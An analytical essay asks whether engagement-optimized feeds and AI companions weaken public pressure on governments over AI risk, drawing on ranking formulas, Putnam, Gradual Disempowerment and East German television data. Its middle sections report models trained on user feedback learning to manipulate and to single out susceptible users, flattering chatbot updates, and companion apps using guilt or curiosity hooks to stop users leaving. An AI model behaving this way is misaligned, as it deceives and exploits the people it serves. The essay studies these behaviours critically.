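# Does engagement-maximizing technology weaken a society's ability to respond to AI risk?

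## The claim and what it would take to be true

Engagement-maximizing technology is any product that its makers tune to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it. Social media feeds are the usual example, and commercial television, which sells its viewers' attention to advertisers, is an older one. AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are among the newest. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the term regardless of the designer's intent, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts once someone relies on it as a companion. Most criticism of these products concerns harm to their users. A newer worry is about politics, particularly the politics of AI.

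The claim is roughly that companies build products that hold attention and, lately, products that meet emotional needs, and that these products weaken public pressure on governments to address AI risk. On this account, people who spend their evenings on them have less time for public meetings, less patience for public issues that develop slowly and perhaps some fondness for the machines. They are then slower to notice that AI is becoming dangerous, care less once they notice and seldom organize. Governments therefore do less about AI risk than they otherwise would.

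"AI risk" here means the danger that people lose control of advanced AI systems, or that someone uses such systems to kill or subjugate people on a large scale. It excludes harm a product does to its user, such as dependence or bad advice, unless that harm changes how people respond to the larger danger.

*How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the European think tank CFG, gives one of the fuller statements of the worry. It describes a loss of agency that nobody feels as coercion, because each interaction is "freely chosen and subjectively satisfying". Across millions of users, CFG argues, this loss reduces a society's collective capacity to understand its situation and take part in democracy. CFG is writing about autonomy in general, so the claim that this also weakens a society's response to AI risk needs its own evidence.

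### The chain of four links

For the claim to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Companies tune products for engagement.
2. People give those products a substantial amount of time or affection.
3. Civic participation, vigilance or collective action falls as a result.
4. Government response to AI risk weakens because of that fall.

The claim as stated is false if any one of its links is false. Proving that companies design for compulsive use, for example, would not show that this design affects politics. Knox and colleagues name engagement metrics and commercial incentives as possible causes of harm from AI companions, but they call most of the causal connections they propose speculative hypotheses for others to test.

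Even if every step in the causal chain holds, the overall effect can be small. Suppose that a tenth of adults become heavy users of some app, and that heavy use makes each of them a fifth less likely to take part in politics. If they previously took part at the average rate, national participation would fall by 2% of its former level, and any effect on government would have to come from that fall. If most of the heavy users never took part in politics anyway, the fall would be even smaller.

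"Weakens" also implies a comparison between a society with engagement-maximizing products and the same society without them, so comparing the society with its own past is not a substitute. A country could pass more AI laws every year and still be less able to respond to AI risk than it would have been without the products. If it passed none, the reason might have nothing to do with them.

### How engagement becomes a design target

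A social media platform has far more posts to offer than anyone will read, so it has to rank them. X, formerly Twitter, made much of its method public in 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out how it works. For each request the system gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts. A neural network estimates, for every candidate, the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

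score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. The probabilities are forecasts, and the company sets the weights based on what each action is worth to it.

In 2023, X's ranking formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao note that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5, and that the formula still adds the weighted terms together. Social Media Today reports that the same release assigns 20 to copying a post's link, 4 to a follow, −59 when the system predicts that the viewer will mute the account, and −234 when it predicts that the viewer will report the post.

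In this example, two posts compete for a viewer's screen: a friend's photo of a garden and a jab at the viewer's politics. The weights below are X's from 2026, but the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jab: probability | Jab: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.030 |
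| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.170 | | 0.343 |

The jab gets twice the score, although the viewer is more than three times as likely to like the photograph. With the old reply weight of 13.5 and everything else unchanged, the jab leads by 1.023 to 0.255. The penalties do limit how far the formula rewards provocation. If the chance of a report rose above about one in 800, the photograph would score higher.

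Replies give the company a less clear signal about the viewer than their weight suggests. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful engagement because replying takes reading and writing, while a like takes a click. In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to reliable outlets, compared with 33.0% on posts linking to unreliable ones. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that points the other way. Researchers surveyed each person's values on a standard scale, then compared the feed of accounts the person followed with the feed X's algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the person's values. Both findings can be right, because people also think quite hard about how to answer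 someone who has annoyed them, and a weighted sum counts both kinds of reply the same way. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, gives a reason why platforms still rank this way: "Engagement is easy to measure".

Developers can tune how a chatbot talks, since it has no list of posts to rank. After a model has learned to predict text, developers score answers it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engagement influences the model through these scores. OpenAI has said that its 2025 GPT-4o update, which turned out too flattering, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal. It also tests candidate models on small groups of users by comparing ratings and usage patterns.

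Other developers go further and include predicted user behaviour in the training reward. A count of returning users does not directly show how to change a model's parameters, so *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) used auxiliary models, trained on live conversations, to predict how users will behave. The main part of the reward still came from a separate model of which answers people prefer, because the behavioural data were noisy.

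In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and the models are now old. The experiment therefore shows that training on user approval creates an incentive to manipulate, but not how much that incentive has shaped any product on sale.

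A reward for longer conversations might also favour romantic talk. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the remaining conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. This is a correlation among people whose use had already become extreme. Romance may prolong a chat, or people settling in for a long chat may turn to romance.

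Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that all three reward longer use. Advertising almost always does, since people who spend more time in an app see more advertisements. The link is weaker for a flat subscription, because an extra hour of conversation adds to the company's computing bill and brings in no extra fee. Longer use then benefits the company only if it makes customers more likely to renew.

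De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, which is when this motive should be most visible. They ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the user's side. Each conversation had four exchanges, followed by a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders judged whether the app's answer used an emotional appeal to keep the user there. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of answers did, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, and some role-played holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, produced no such answers.

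The same researchers then tested whether the appeals work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a bot called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, assigned at random. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When Jessie instead said there was one more thing to tell them before they went, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The guilty, needy and coercive replies fell in between, at 0.93 to 1.59 messages. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the response to the pushier replies. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. Of the people who kept talking after one of the appeals, about three quarters repeated that they meant to leave.

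In a later experiment, people said they would be more likely to quit the app after the needy and coercive lines. The curiosity hook, which was the most effective tactic, did no worse than a neutral goodbye, so it was also among the least damaging to the company's reputation.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is sound evidence that a single line of text can delay an exit. But the delay was under a minute and a half, in a paid session with an unfamiliar bot, which falls far short of showing that anyone spends more hours a week with companions. The audit also doesn't establish whether the companies intended the behaviour. Several of the apps host large libraries of characters, some written by users, and a clingy goodbye could come from whoever wrote the character. The audit found no such goodbyes on Flourish, which suggests that a company can avoid them if it wants to.

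Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month. This suggests that use is common but not necessarily heavy, and for the claim to be true, there would have to be a good deal of heavy use.

### What a society has to be able to do

Response capacity is a society's ability to notice a danger, give it priority, act together on it and turn the resulting public pressure into policy. A society can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Noticing requires only that enough people know the danger exists and roughly what it is. Giving it priority is harder, since a voter may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and then choose a candidate based on rents and hospitals. Acting together means joining groups, donating, marching or writing to a representative, all of which take time and depend on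 other people doing the same. Pressure becomes policy only if officials respond to it. Political scientists use the term "democratic responsiveness" for the degree to which government policy moves with what citizens want.

A product could help at one of these stages and hurt at another. A feed full of alarming clips might help people notice AI risk but make it hard to keep the subject a priority, because something else is alarming the next day. The proposed mechanisms (displacement of civic time, pacification, fragmentation of the public and attachment to AI systems) also affect different stages, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

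The final stage also depends on factors unrelated to feeds or chatbots. Officials may ignore a well-organized public, or they may act without one because scientists, security agencies or AI companies have persuaded them. In either case, a fall in participation would change AI policy very little. It would change policy a lot if public pressure were the main check on industry lobbying, but whether it is would have to be established for each government.

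### Telling cause from correlation

Suppose a survey finds that heavy television viewers are less active in politics. Watching television may have made them less active, or people who were already lonely, ill or bored by politics may watch more. In the second case, taking the television away would not make them more active. Adjusting for factors such as age and income helps only with the differences researchers measured.

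A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a difference in exposure that arose by chance. Imagine that a television signal reaches one valley while a ridge blocks it from the next. Nobody chose a valley for its politics, so if the two were alike before the transmitter went up, a later gap in turnout probably comes from the signal. Suppose the signal raises the share of regular viewers by 50 percentage points and lowers turnout by 2 points. If it changed turnout only through viewing, dividing 2 by 0.5 gives a drop of 4 percentage points in the likelihood of voting among people who became viewers because of it. The comparison fails if the ridge also affected turnout in another way, such as by cutting the second valley off from roads and jobs.

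In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who use a product and are willing to stop for a payment. They pay a random subset to stop for some weeks, then compare that group's answers and behaviour with those of the people who carried on. Because the subset is chosen at random, the two groups should differ only by chance beforehand. The results apply most directly to people who would accept the money.

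Stopping is also different from never having started. In a related 2023 trial on X, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (Nature Asia, 2026). Moving people onto the algorithmic feed raised their engagement, shifted their policy priorities in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative activists. Moving people off it had little effect on their views or on whom they followed (Nature Asia, 2026). One plausible reason is that people keep following the accounts they followed while using the algorithm. So if a break from a platform has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the earlier years of use had none.

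Short trials have a more basic limit when the question is about a whole society. A person who leaves a platform for a month still has friends on it, and still lives in a town where clubs may have closed years ago and political parties already tailor their campaigns to the feed. The people who kept using the platform live in the same town. If the platform has changed the town, it has changed it for both groups, so comparing them misses that effect. A month is also too short to show slow changes, such as children growing up without the habit of going to meetings.

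CFG similarly complains that most studies of social media reduce use to a single figure for screen time, which averages over very different people and products. Meanwhile, the platforms hold detailed long-run data that could support better research. This is a fair explanation of why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't justify assuming what the missing data would show.

Natural experiments can run for years and cover entire regions, which makes them better suited to studying slow change, but the ones with long records concern older media. Deactivation experiments can test the products people use now, but only for a few weeks. Neither design can easily test the last link in the chain, because researchers can't randomly assign national governments. Evidence for that link has to come from what particular legislatures did when the public did or didn't press them.

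## The argument that satisfying AI weakens resistance to AI

Long before chatbots, writers worried that pleasure would make people politically passive. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government keeps order with casual sex, immersive films called feelies, and soma, a drug that takes away unhappiness. Almost nobody objects to being governed this way, so rebellion is rare.

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, the media critic Neil Postman (1985) applied Huxley's *Brave New World* to American television. He contrasted Huxley with George Orwell, whose tyrants rule through pain and censorship. Censorship is unnecessary if people would rather watch something amusing than learn what they are missing. Postman thought the damage came from turning news and politics into entertainment, because viewers then stopped taking them seriously. He did not object to programmes that were merely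 silly. He also complained that people hear about far more than they can act on, a problem he described as the "information-action ratio". A viewer who learns of a distant disaster forms an opinion but has no way to act on it, and the same is probably true of most people who hear news about AI risk.

In *The Strange Disappearance of Civic America* (1996), the political scientist Robert Putnam used surveys to look for television's effects. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of Americans who had attended a rally or speech fell by 36%, and the share who had worked for a political party fell by 56%. Among people of similar age, education and income, those who watched more television belonged to fewer groups, and those who read more newspapers belonged to more. Putnam estimated that the growth in viewing might directly explain a quarter to a half of the fall in "social capital", his term for the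 networks, norms and trust that help people act together. He conceded that most such studies can't separate cause from effect, although one study of television's arrival in three Canadian towns found a drop in community activities.

Most of the decline came from younger generations replacing older ones. Americans born after about 1930 joined and voted less than their elders, and they didn't catch up as they aged. Putnam blamed television, which spread from about 10% of American homes in 1950 to 90% in 1959. The dates fit only loosely, because the decline began among people who had grown up without television. Someone born in 1932 was already 18 in 1950. In *The Public Vanishes*, a review of Putnam's book *Bowling Alone*, Starr (2000) objects that the data cannot show why the generations differ. Starr finds it just as plausible that the Depression and the Second World War drew people into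 public life, and that later decades gave people less reason to take part.

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) extended this worry to intelligent aliens, asking why nobody has detected them if they ought to be common. His answer was that "they just get addicted to computer games". Evolved minds seek cues of survival and reproduction, such as sweet food or friendly company, and technology improves at faking these cues faster than minds improve at resisting the fakes. His explanation is speculative, since the only evidence is that nobody has detected aliens, which could have many other causes. But the idea of a race between a product and people's resistance to it reappears in the argument about AI.

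### The culture argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the AI version. Its general thesis is that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and more or less willing. If AI can do their work better or more cheaply, that reason weakens, and people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power.

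The part of the paper about culture bears most directly on companions. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Many people lack affection, and AI can supply it.
2. Societies have not yet developed "cultural antibodies" to this kind of product.
3. Optimization for engagement improves the product faster than societies adapt to it.
4. People may not notice what is happening, or may fail to coordinate against it, until it is too late.

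Drinking customs are an example of what a cultural antibody might be. Societies have had centuries to develop customs about who drinks, when and how much, and a person who drinks alone in the morning knows that friends will worry. Few people have a comparable sense of how many hours with an affectionate chatbot is too many. Developers can also release a new version of a chatbot before the public has formed a view of the old one.

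*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay otherwise sceptical of the paper, says it gives a good reason why this race could go worse than earlier ones. Cultures that left people unable to work used to fail, which limited how far a culture could drift. If machines do the work, a society could keep habits that would once have ruined it.

The fourth step is the hardest to accept, because people do often notice when things are going badly. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. If voters want the government to protect human jobs, for example, companies that gain by replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping opinion, so the voters face stronger opposition just when they most need protection. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, compares the usual objection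 to a shell game. The objection is that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, so each system seems to have another to correct it. But if all of them are coming to rely less on people at the same time, none can be depended on to correct the others.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture an even larger role, arguing that the whole spiral begins there because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also treats the danger as already demonstrated because, it claims, recommendation algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections. The work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to have measured most of those effects.

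The claim about engagement-maximizing products is narrower than the thesis of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It requires only that AI companions reduce public pressure while governments are deciding how to handle advanced AI, not that they end human influence. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that existing models of the process assume that society can still think and function well enough. If engagement-maximizing products had already damaged that ability, those models would be too optimistic.

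### Companions and the friction of democracy

Another argument for the claim draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han. In *Psychopolitics*, Han argues that power in the digital age works through people's sense of freedom, so that they submit to it voluntarily. In *The Expulsion of the Other*, he adds that modern societies have become intolerant of whatever is strange or challenging. De Alencar (2025), in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, applies both ideas to AI companions, which users seek out willingly and which never contradict or confront them. De Alencar argues that people gradually lose the ability to listen to others and negotiate disagreements, which democracy depends on.

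Han's critique is broader than chatbots. According to Picchione (2023) in *Byung-Chul Han*, it also covers capitalism and the "achievement society". If Han is right about all of this, AI companions may be one symptom among many, and a society without them might not handle disagreement much better.

De Freitas and colleagues found companions making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which suggests that they are also less agreeable than the argument supposes. It is not obvious, either, that people get involved in politics because they tolerate disagreement. Starr thinks they take part because they want something, often something highly partisan, and return when the stakes are compelling. A movement against AI companies can work even if its members don't enjoy hearing the companies' point of view, as long as they can tolerate one another.

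### Four mechanisms and what they predict

These arguments run together several ways in which a product could weaken response capacity. Separating them makes the claim easier to test.

**Displacement** happens when time on a product replaces time with other people or in civic life. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI companions lead people to withdraw from human relationships, which weakens the bonds they need for collective decisions and mutual help in a crisis. Displacement should mostly affect activities that take up evenings, such as canvassing or running a local group. It should affect voting much less, because voting takes only an hour every year or two. Displacement can reduce civic activity without changing people's opinions about AI.

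More screen time doesn't necessarily mean less civic life, however. Putnam reports that people who work longer hours watch almost 30% less television but spend no less time on organizations. New users of AI companions might likewise take the hours from television or another app rather than from civic groups.

**Pacification** means that a satisfying product makes people more content with conditions they would otherwise resist. Postman wrote that tyrants have always valued amusements "as a means of pacifying discontent". *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which public crises have tended to produce shared grief and outrage that help people recognize a common problem and act on it. Someone who takes that distress to a personal AI may get relief in private, which weakens the shared pressure to act. If so, the effect should be easiest to see just after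 an alarming incident, when people who use AI companions should be less angry than similar people who don't.

Even if satisfying AI does pacify people, it could weaken protests over job losses while leaving fear of catastrophe mostly intact. A worker who has lost a job to AI has a present grievance, which talking to a friendly chatbot might ease. The belief that people could lose control of AI systems is a prediction, and a contented person can hold it just as firmly and may feel they have more to lose.

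**Fragmentation** occurs when competition for attention divides or angers the public so much that it cannot keep a shared priority. Postman quotes the television newscaster Robert MacNeil on the rule that no problem should hold the viewer's attention for more than a few seconds. Feeds that reward replies also give people a reason to post provocative things. People may notice AI risk early and feel strongly about it, but the response fails later because they move on to another subject or the parties take opposite positions on AI risk.

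**Attachment** is a bond with an AI system that makes people less wary of AI or ready to defend it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a political bloc of "AI-loyalists", which could include people who depend on the industry for a living and people who prefer AI companionship. Attachment can raise political participation, since someone who fears losing a companion has a reason to organize. It is also specific to AI, so studies of television provide little evidence about it. The bond might not extend beyond one product, since a user could adore a chatbot but distrust the company that can switch it off.

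| Mechanism | What the public should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Opinions much the same, fewer people at meetings | New users keep up civic activities and cut other screen time |
| Pacification | Calm, with few demands | Users are as angry about AI as similar non-users, or angrier |
| Fragmentation | Agitated, but divided or soon distracted | Concern about AI lasts and crosses party lines |
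| Attachment | Users friendlier to AI than other people | Users want laws on AI as strict as similar non-users want |

### Can both calm and outrage support the claim?

Pacification predicts a calm public and fragmentation an agitated one, so evidence for one can be evidence against the other. Suppose researchers pay people to give up a feed for two months. If those people become more dissatisfied with the government, the feed had apparently been keeping them content, which supports pacification. If they calm down, the feed had been agitating them, which supports fragmentation and counts against pacification, at least for that product. The trial can't test the overall claim if either result would be counted as support for it.

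This is a serious problem for the loose form of the claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. Its defender says that engagement-maximizing products are equally likely to make the public calm or agitated. If calm and agitation are also equally likely when the claim is false, then observing either one leaves the probability at 50%.

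Now suppose that the defender commits to pacification, and says that calm has an 80% chance if the claim is true. The calculation is then:

- if the public is calm, the odds change by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the probability rises to about 62%;
- if the public is agitated, they change by a factor of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability falls to about 29%.

The claim can gain support only if its defender accepts that it could also lose some.

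A defender of this argument can fairly reply that AI companions may soothe people while feeds inflame them. But the defender then has to predict which product will have which effect, and on whom. If companions calm the same people whom feeds have angered, the effects might also offset each other, and a society with both products could end up about as ready to protest as one with neither.

Both mechanisms would lead to the same final outcome, a weaker government response. Nobody can observe the same society without the products, so researchers have to test the mechanisms at the earlier steps, where their predicted effects differ.

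### Would people push back?

Jedlička's main criticism is that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. According to Jedlička, all the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh make matters worse. Neither scenario has a loop in which harm provokes opposition that then limits the harm. Such opposition has many precedents. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have struck for rules on AI.

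Jedlička adds a psychological reason to expect a backlash. According to reactance theory, people who believe something threatens a freedom they value become motivated to restore that freedom. An AI companion that seems to watch or steer its users could therefore turn them against AI as easily as it could make them loyal to it. If enough people expect a drastic change in AI, their reaction may also redirect the technology before the change arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

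The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look because they show people fighting machines that hurt them. The power loom threatened weavers' living and gave them no comfort in exchange, whereas people use AI companions because they like them. Reactance also requires people to feel a loss of freedom, and the worry about companions is that users won't feel one. Jedlička's objection is stronger against the idea that satisfaction with one product spreads to AI in general. The same industry can supply a person's favourite chatbot and eliminate that person's job, and there is no obvious reason why liking the chatbot should determine the person's view of AI.

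A revolt might also come too late to achieve much, if people had already lost control of AI systems. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and warns against survivorship bias, since past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would hold back a revolt.

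### Have societies adapted to earlier media?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers two reasons why people would adapt. People exploited by AI products will visibly do badly, while those who choose better products will gain status, and others will copy them. A slow problem also leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Its author guesses that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

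Copying successful people might well reduce the harm that AI companions do to their users. It is much less likely to protect a society's ability to respond to AI risk, because political passivity does almost no harm to the passive person. Someone who spends every evening with an agreeable chatbot and never contacts a legislator may have a good job and a happy life. The harm from their silence is spread thinly across everyone, so a person looking for a life to imitate would see nothing wrong with theirs.

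The same essay also sketches a future in which adaptation fails, and its author found the sketch more convincing than expected. In it, people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and companies sell them systems that are subtly addictive and flattering. Those who want the truth become a minority, whose warnings others take as an attack on their own status.

Television is the obvious precedent, and Putnam's critics dispute how much harm it did. The American Prospect's *Unsolved Mysteries* (2001), a reply to his article, argues that the decline would look less striking with better measures of participation. The fuller data in *Bowling Alone* mostly support Putnam on this point. Starr, who doubts much of the book's explanation, accepts that civic engagement fell. In a long-running Roper poll, the share of Americans who had done none of a dozen civic activities, such as signing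 a petition or attending a public meeting, rose from 46% to 64% in twenty years. Civic activity fell by 44% among people under 30 and by 11% among those over 60. Whatever the cause, participation did not recover within a generation.

People did partly change how they took part. Starr describes a shift from groups with local chapters to groups whose members send a cheque and leave the work to professionals in Washington. He and Putnam both count this as a loss, since the members never meet. It is less clearly a loss for a society's ability to respond to AI risk. Professional advocates can press a government for years on behalf of people who would never give up an evening to do it themselves, though the advocates may be easier to ignore if nobody believes the members would turn out to vote.

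Falling civic participation doesn't always weaken a society's response to danger. In 1987, well into the decline that Putnam describes, the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which began phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The danger was invisible, slow and global, and nearly every American home already had a television. Scientists and diplomats did much of the work behind the treaty. One case can't show that mass participation is unnecessary, particularly against an industry as rich as AI, but it is consistent with the view that money and institutions limit the response to AI risk more than public attention does.

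## West German television in East Germany

East Germany offers the closest historical test of pacification. Most East Germans could watch both their own television channels, which the ruling party censored, and West German channels from across the border. The Dresden district, in the south-east, was mostly out of range because of its terrain and its distance from the transmitters.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television made young East Germans more supportive of the communist regime, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment. Scholars and Western governments had long believed that such broadcasts weakened communist rule by letting viewers check official propaganda against real news and compare their living standards with Western ones.

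The channels, ARD and ZDF, were public broadcasters rather than commercial ones, so the study tests how entertainment affects people's politics, not how optimizing for engagement does.

### How the estimate works

The data come from the Central Institute for Youth Research, a state body that advised the East German authorities on youth policy. Between November 1988 and February 1989 it surveyed 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. Their average age was 23. Party officials had to approve the questions. To persuade people that their answers were anonymous, the researchers gave whole groups, such as lecture classes, unmarked questionnaires and collected them in a sealed urn. Some respondents probably still hid their views, but this would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden hid them more or less often than people elsewhere.

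In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television and 5% watched it daily. In the other seven districts, 2% never watched and 65% watched daily.

Kern and Hainmueller used living outside the Dresden district as an instrumental variable, meaning a chance difference in exposure, such as one caused by a ridge between two valleys. They did not rely on comparing viewers with non-viewers, because people in Dresden who made the effort to find a signal may have been unusually fed up with the regime.

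Among people who answered the viewing question, 98% outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a gap of 66 percentage points. The published estimate implies that people outside Dresden scored about 0.14 points higher on a four-point scale of how attached they felt to East Germany. Dividing 0.14 by 0.66 gives the effect of watching on people whose viewing depended on where they lived, roughly 0.22 points.

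Adjusting for age, gender and parents' occupations raises the estimates slightly:

| Statement (1 = fully disagree, 4 = fully agree) | Viewers minus non-viewers | Instrumental-variable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | −0.079 | 0.205 |
| Feel closely attached to East Germany | −0.013 | 0.258 |
| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | −0.014 | 0.193 |

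In the direct comparison, television appeared to make no difference. In most versions of the analysis, the instrumental-variable estimates range from about 0.19 to 0.26, or a fifth to a quarter of the step from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". Kern and Hainmueller describe this as an 11 to 15% increase in support.

Nearly all the people in the study without West German television lived in one district, Dresden, so anything else peculiar to Dresden could explain the result. Kern and Hainmueller checked 24 social and economic indicators, from housing space to air pollution, and found nothing unusual about the district. It had also voted much like the others in 1946, before television arrived. Few people could have moved to get a signal, because East Germans moved to another county only once every 64 years on average. The best evidence against this concern comes from a 1984 survey that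 included 167 people in Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had little reception. Using Greifswald instead of Dresden as the comparison again gave a positive effect.

People in Dresden knew that most other East Germans could watch Western television. By the 1980s, 85 to 90% of East Germans regularly watched Western channels, and residents of areas with poor reception complained to the authorities. Part of the gap could therefore come from resentment among people who were left out, rather than contentment among those who watched. The survey can't separate the two. This matters for the claim about AI because in a society without AI companions, nobody would resent being left out.

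### Escape or deterrence

West German television could have raised support for the East German regime in two ways. It might have deterred viewers from wanting a Western system by showing them unemployment, crime and drug abuse. Or it might have made life under the regime easier to bear by giving them an escape from queues, shortages and indoctrination. Only the second is pacification, because viewers who decide that capitalism looks worse have been persuaded, rightly or wrongly.

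Kern and Hainmueller tested deterrence and escape as explanations with two further questions, which about 1,150 of the respondents answered. If deterrence was the explanation, viewers should have felt less attached to West Germany. Their attachment was 0.17 to 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. If escape was the explanation, viewers should have been happier with their options for spending free time. Their satisfaction was about 0.40 points higher on a five-point scale, a clearly significant result. Consistent with escape, East Germans said in other surveys that they watched television mainly for entertainment, and they asked for more entertainment and less politics on their own channels.

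This makes escape the better explanation but doesn't quite prove it. Answers to the leisure question show that people enjoyed having the channels, but that enjoyment may not be what changed their view of the government.

### Exit visas and the party's change of mind

Applying to leave East Germany for good was a risky way to show discontent, since applicants could lose their jobs and passports and face prosecution. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, against an average of 7.45 across the eight districts. Television clearly wasn't the only influence, because East Berlin had good reception and still came second, with 11.8.

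The pattern within the Dresden district is more persuasive, because some of its counties did get a signal. From 1985 to 1988, counties with no reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year, and counties with full or partial reception averaged 2.82. In each of the four years, the rate in counties with partial reception fell between the rates in the other two groups. But the comparison covers only 16 counties, and just three had full reception.

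The party also became more tolerant of Western television. In 1961 its youth squads tore down roof antennas that pointed west. By the 1980s state housing companies were sometimes paying for shared antennas that carried Western channels. In Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials begged the authorities to leave it alone. They reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn every application to leave the country. The officials had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish, but they evidently expected the argument to persuade their superiors. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

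It did so partly because people had organized. When the authorities ordered the removal of a dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, large protests broke out, and local party officials warned of confrontations with thousands of citizens. West German television apparently made people more content with the regime, but they were also willing to defend their access to it against the regime. Their response was closer to attachment than to pacification, and it shows that people who mostly want entertainment can still act together when someone threatens to take it away.

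### The regime fell anyway

The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, nine months after the survey ended. About two thirds of respondents had agreed that political power in East Germany was exercised in ways consistent with their views. Either many of them were hiding what they thought, or their support was too weak to last through the first serious crisis.

This doesn't refute Kern and Hainmueller, who estimated a difference between two groups, not the regime's stability. The regime might have fallen sooner without Western television. But if television had been holding people back, people in places without it should have protested earlier or more often once the revolution began. Researchers have checked whether they did.

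Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties that had no Western television with similar counties that did. He found no evidence that reception changed how fast or how far protest spread. In a survey of college students, those who watched Western television were no more likely to have joined a protest. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, reached the same conclusion with a better map of reception. They estimated the signal in each county from the terrain and transmitter positions (Good Authority, *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, 2015). They then compared the counties' records of 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, adjusting for more than 20 other characteristics. Reception made no detectable difference to protests overall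 or to the first protest in each county.

Both studies tested the popular belief that Western television helped the revolution. Their null result is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that it pacified people. A modest rise in stated support for the regime, measured in the winter, was not matched by any visible difference in who protested that autumn.

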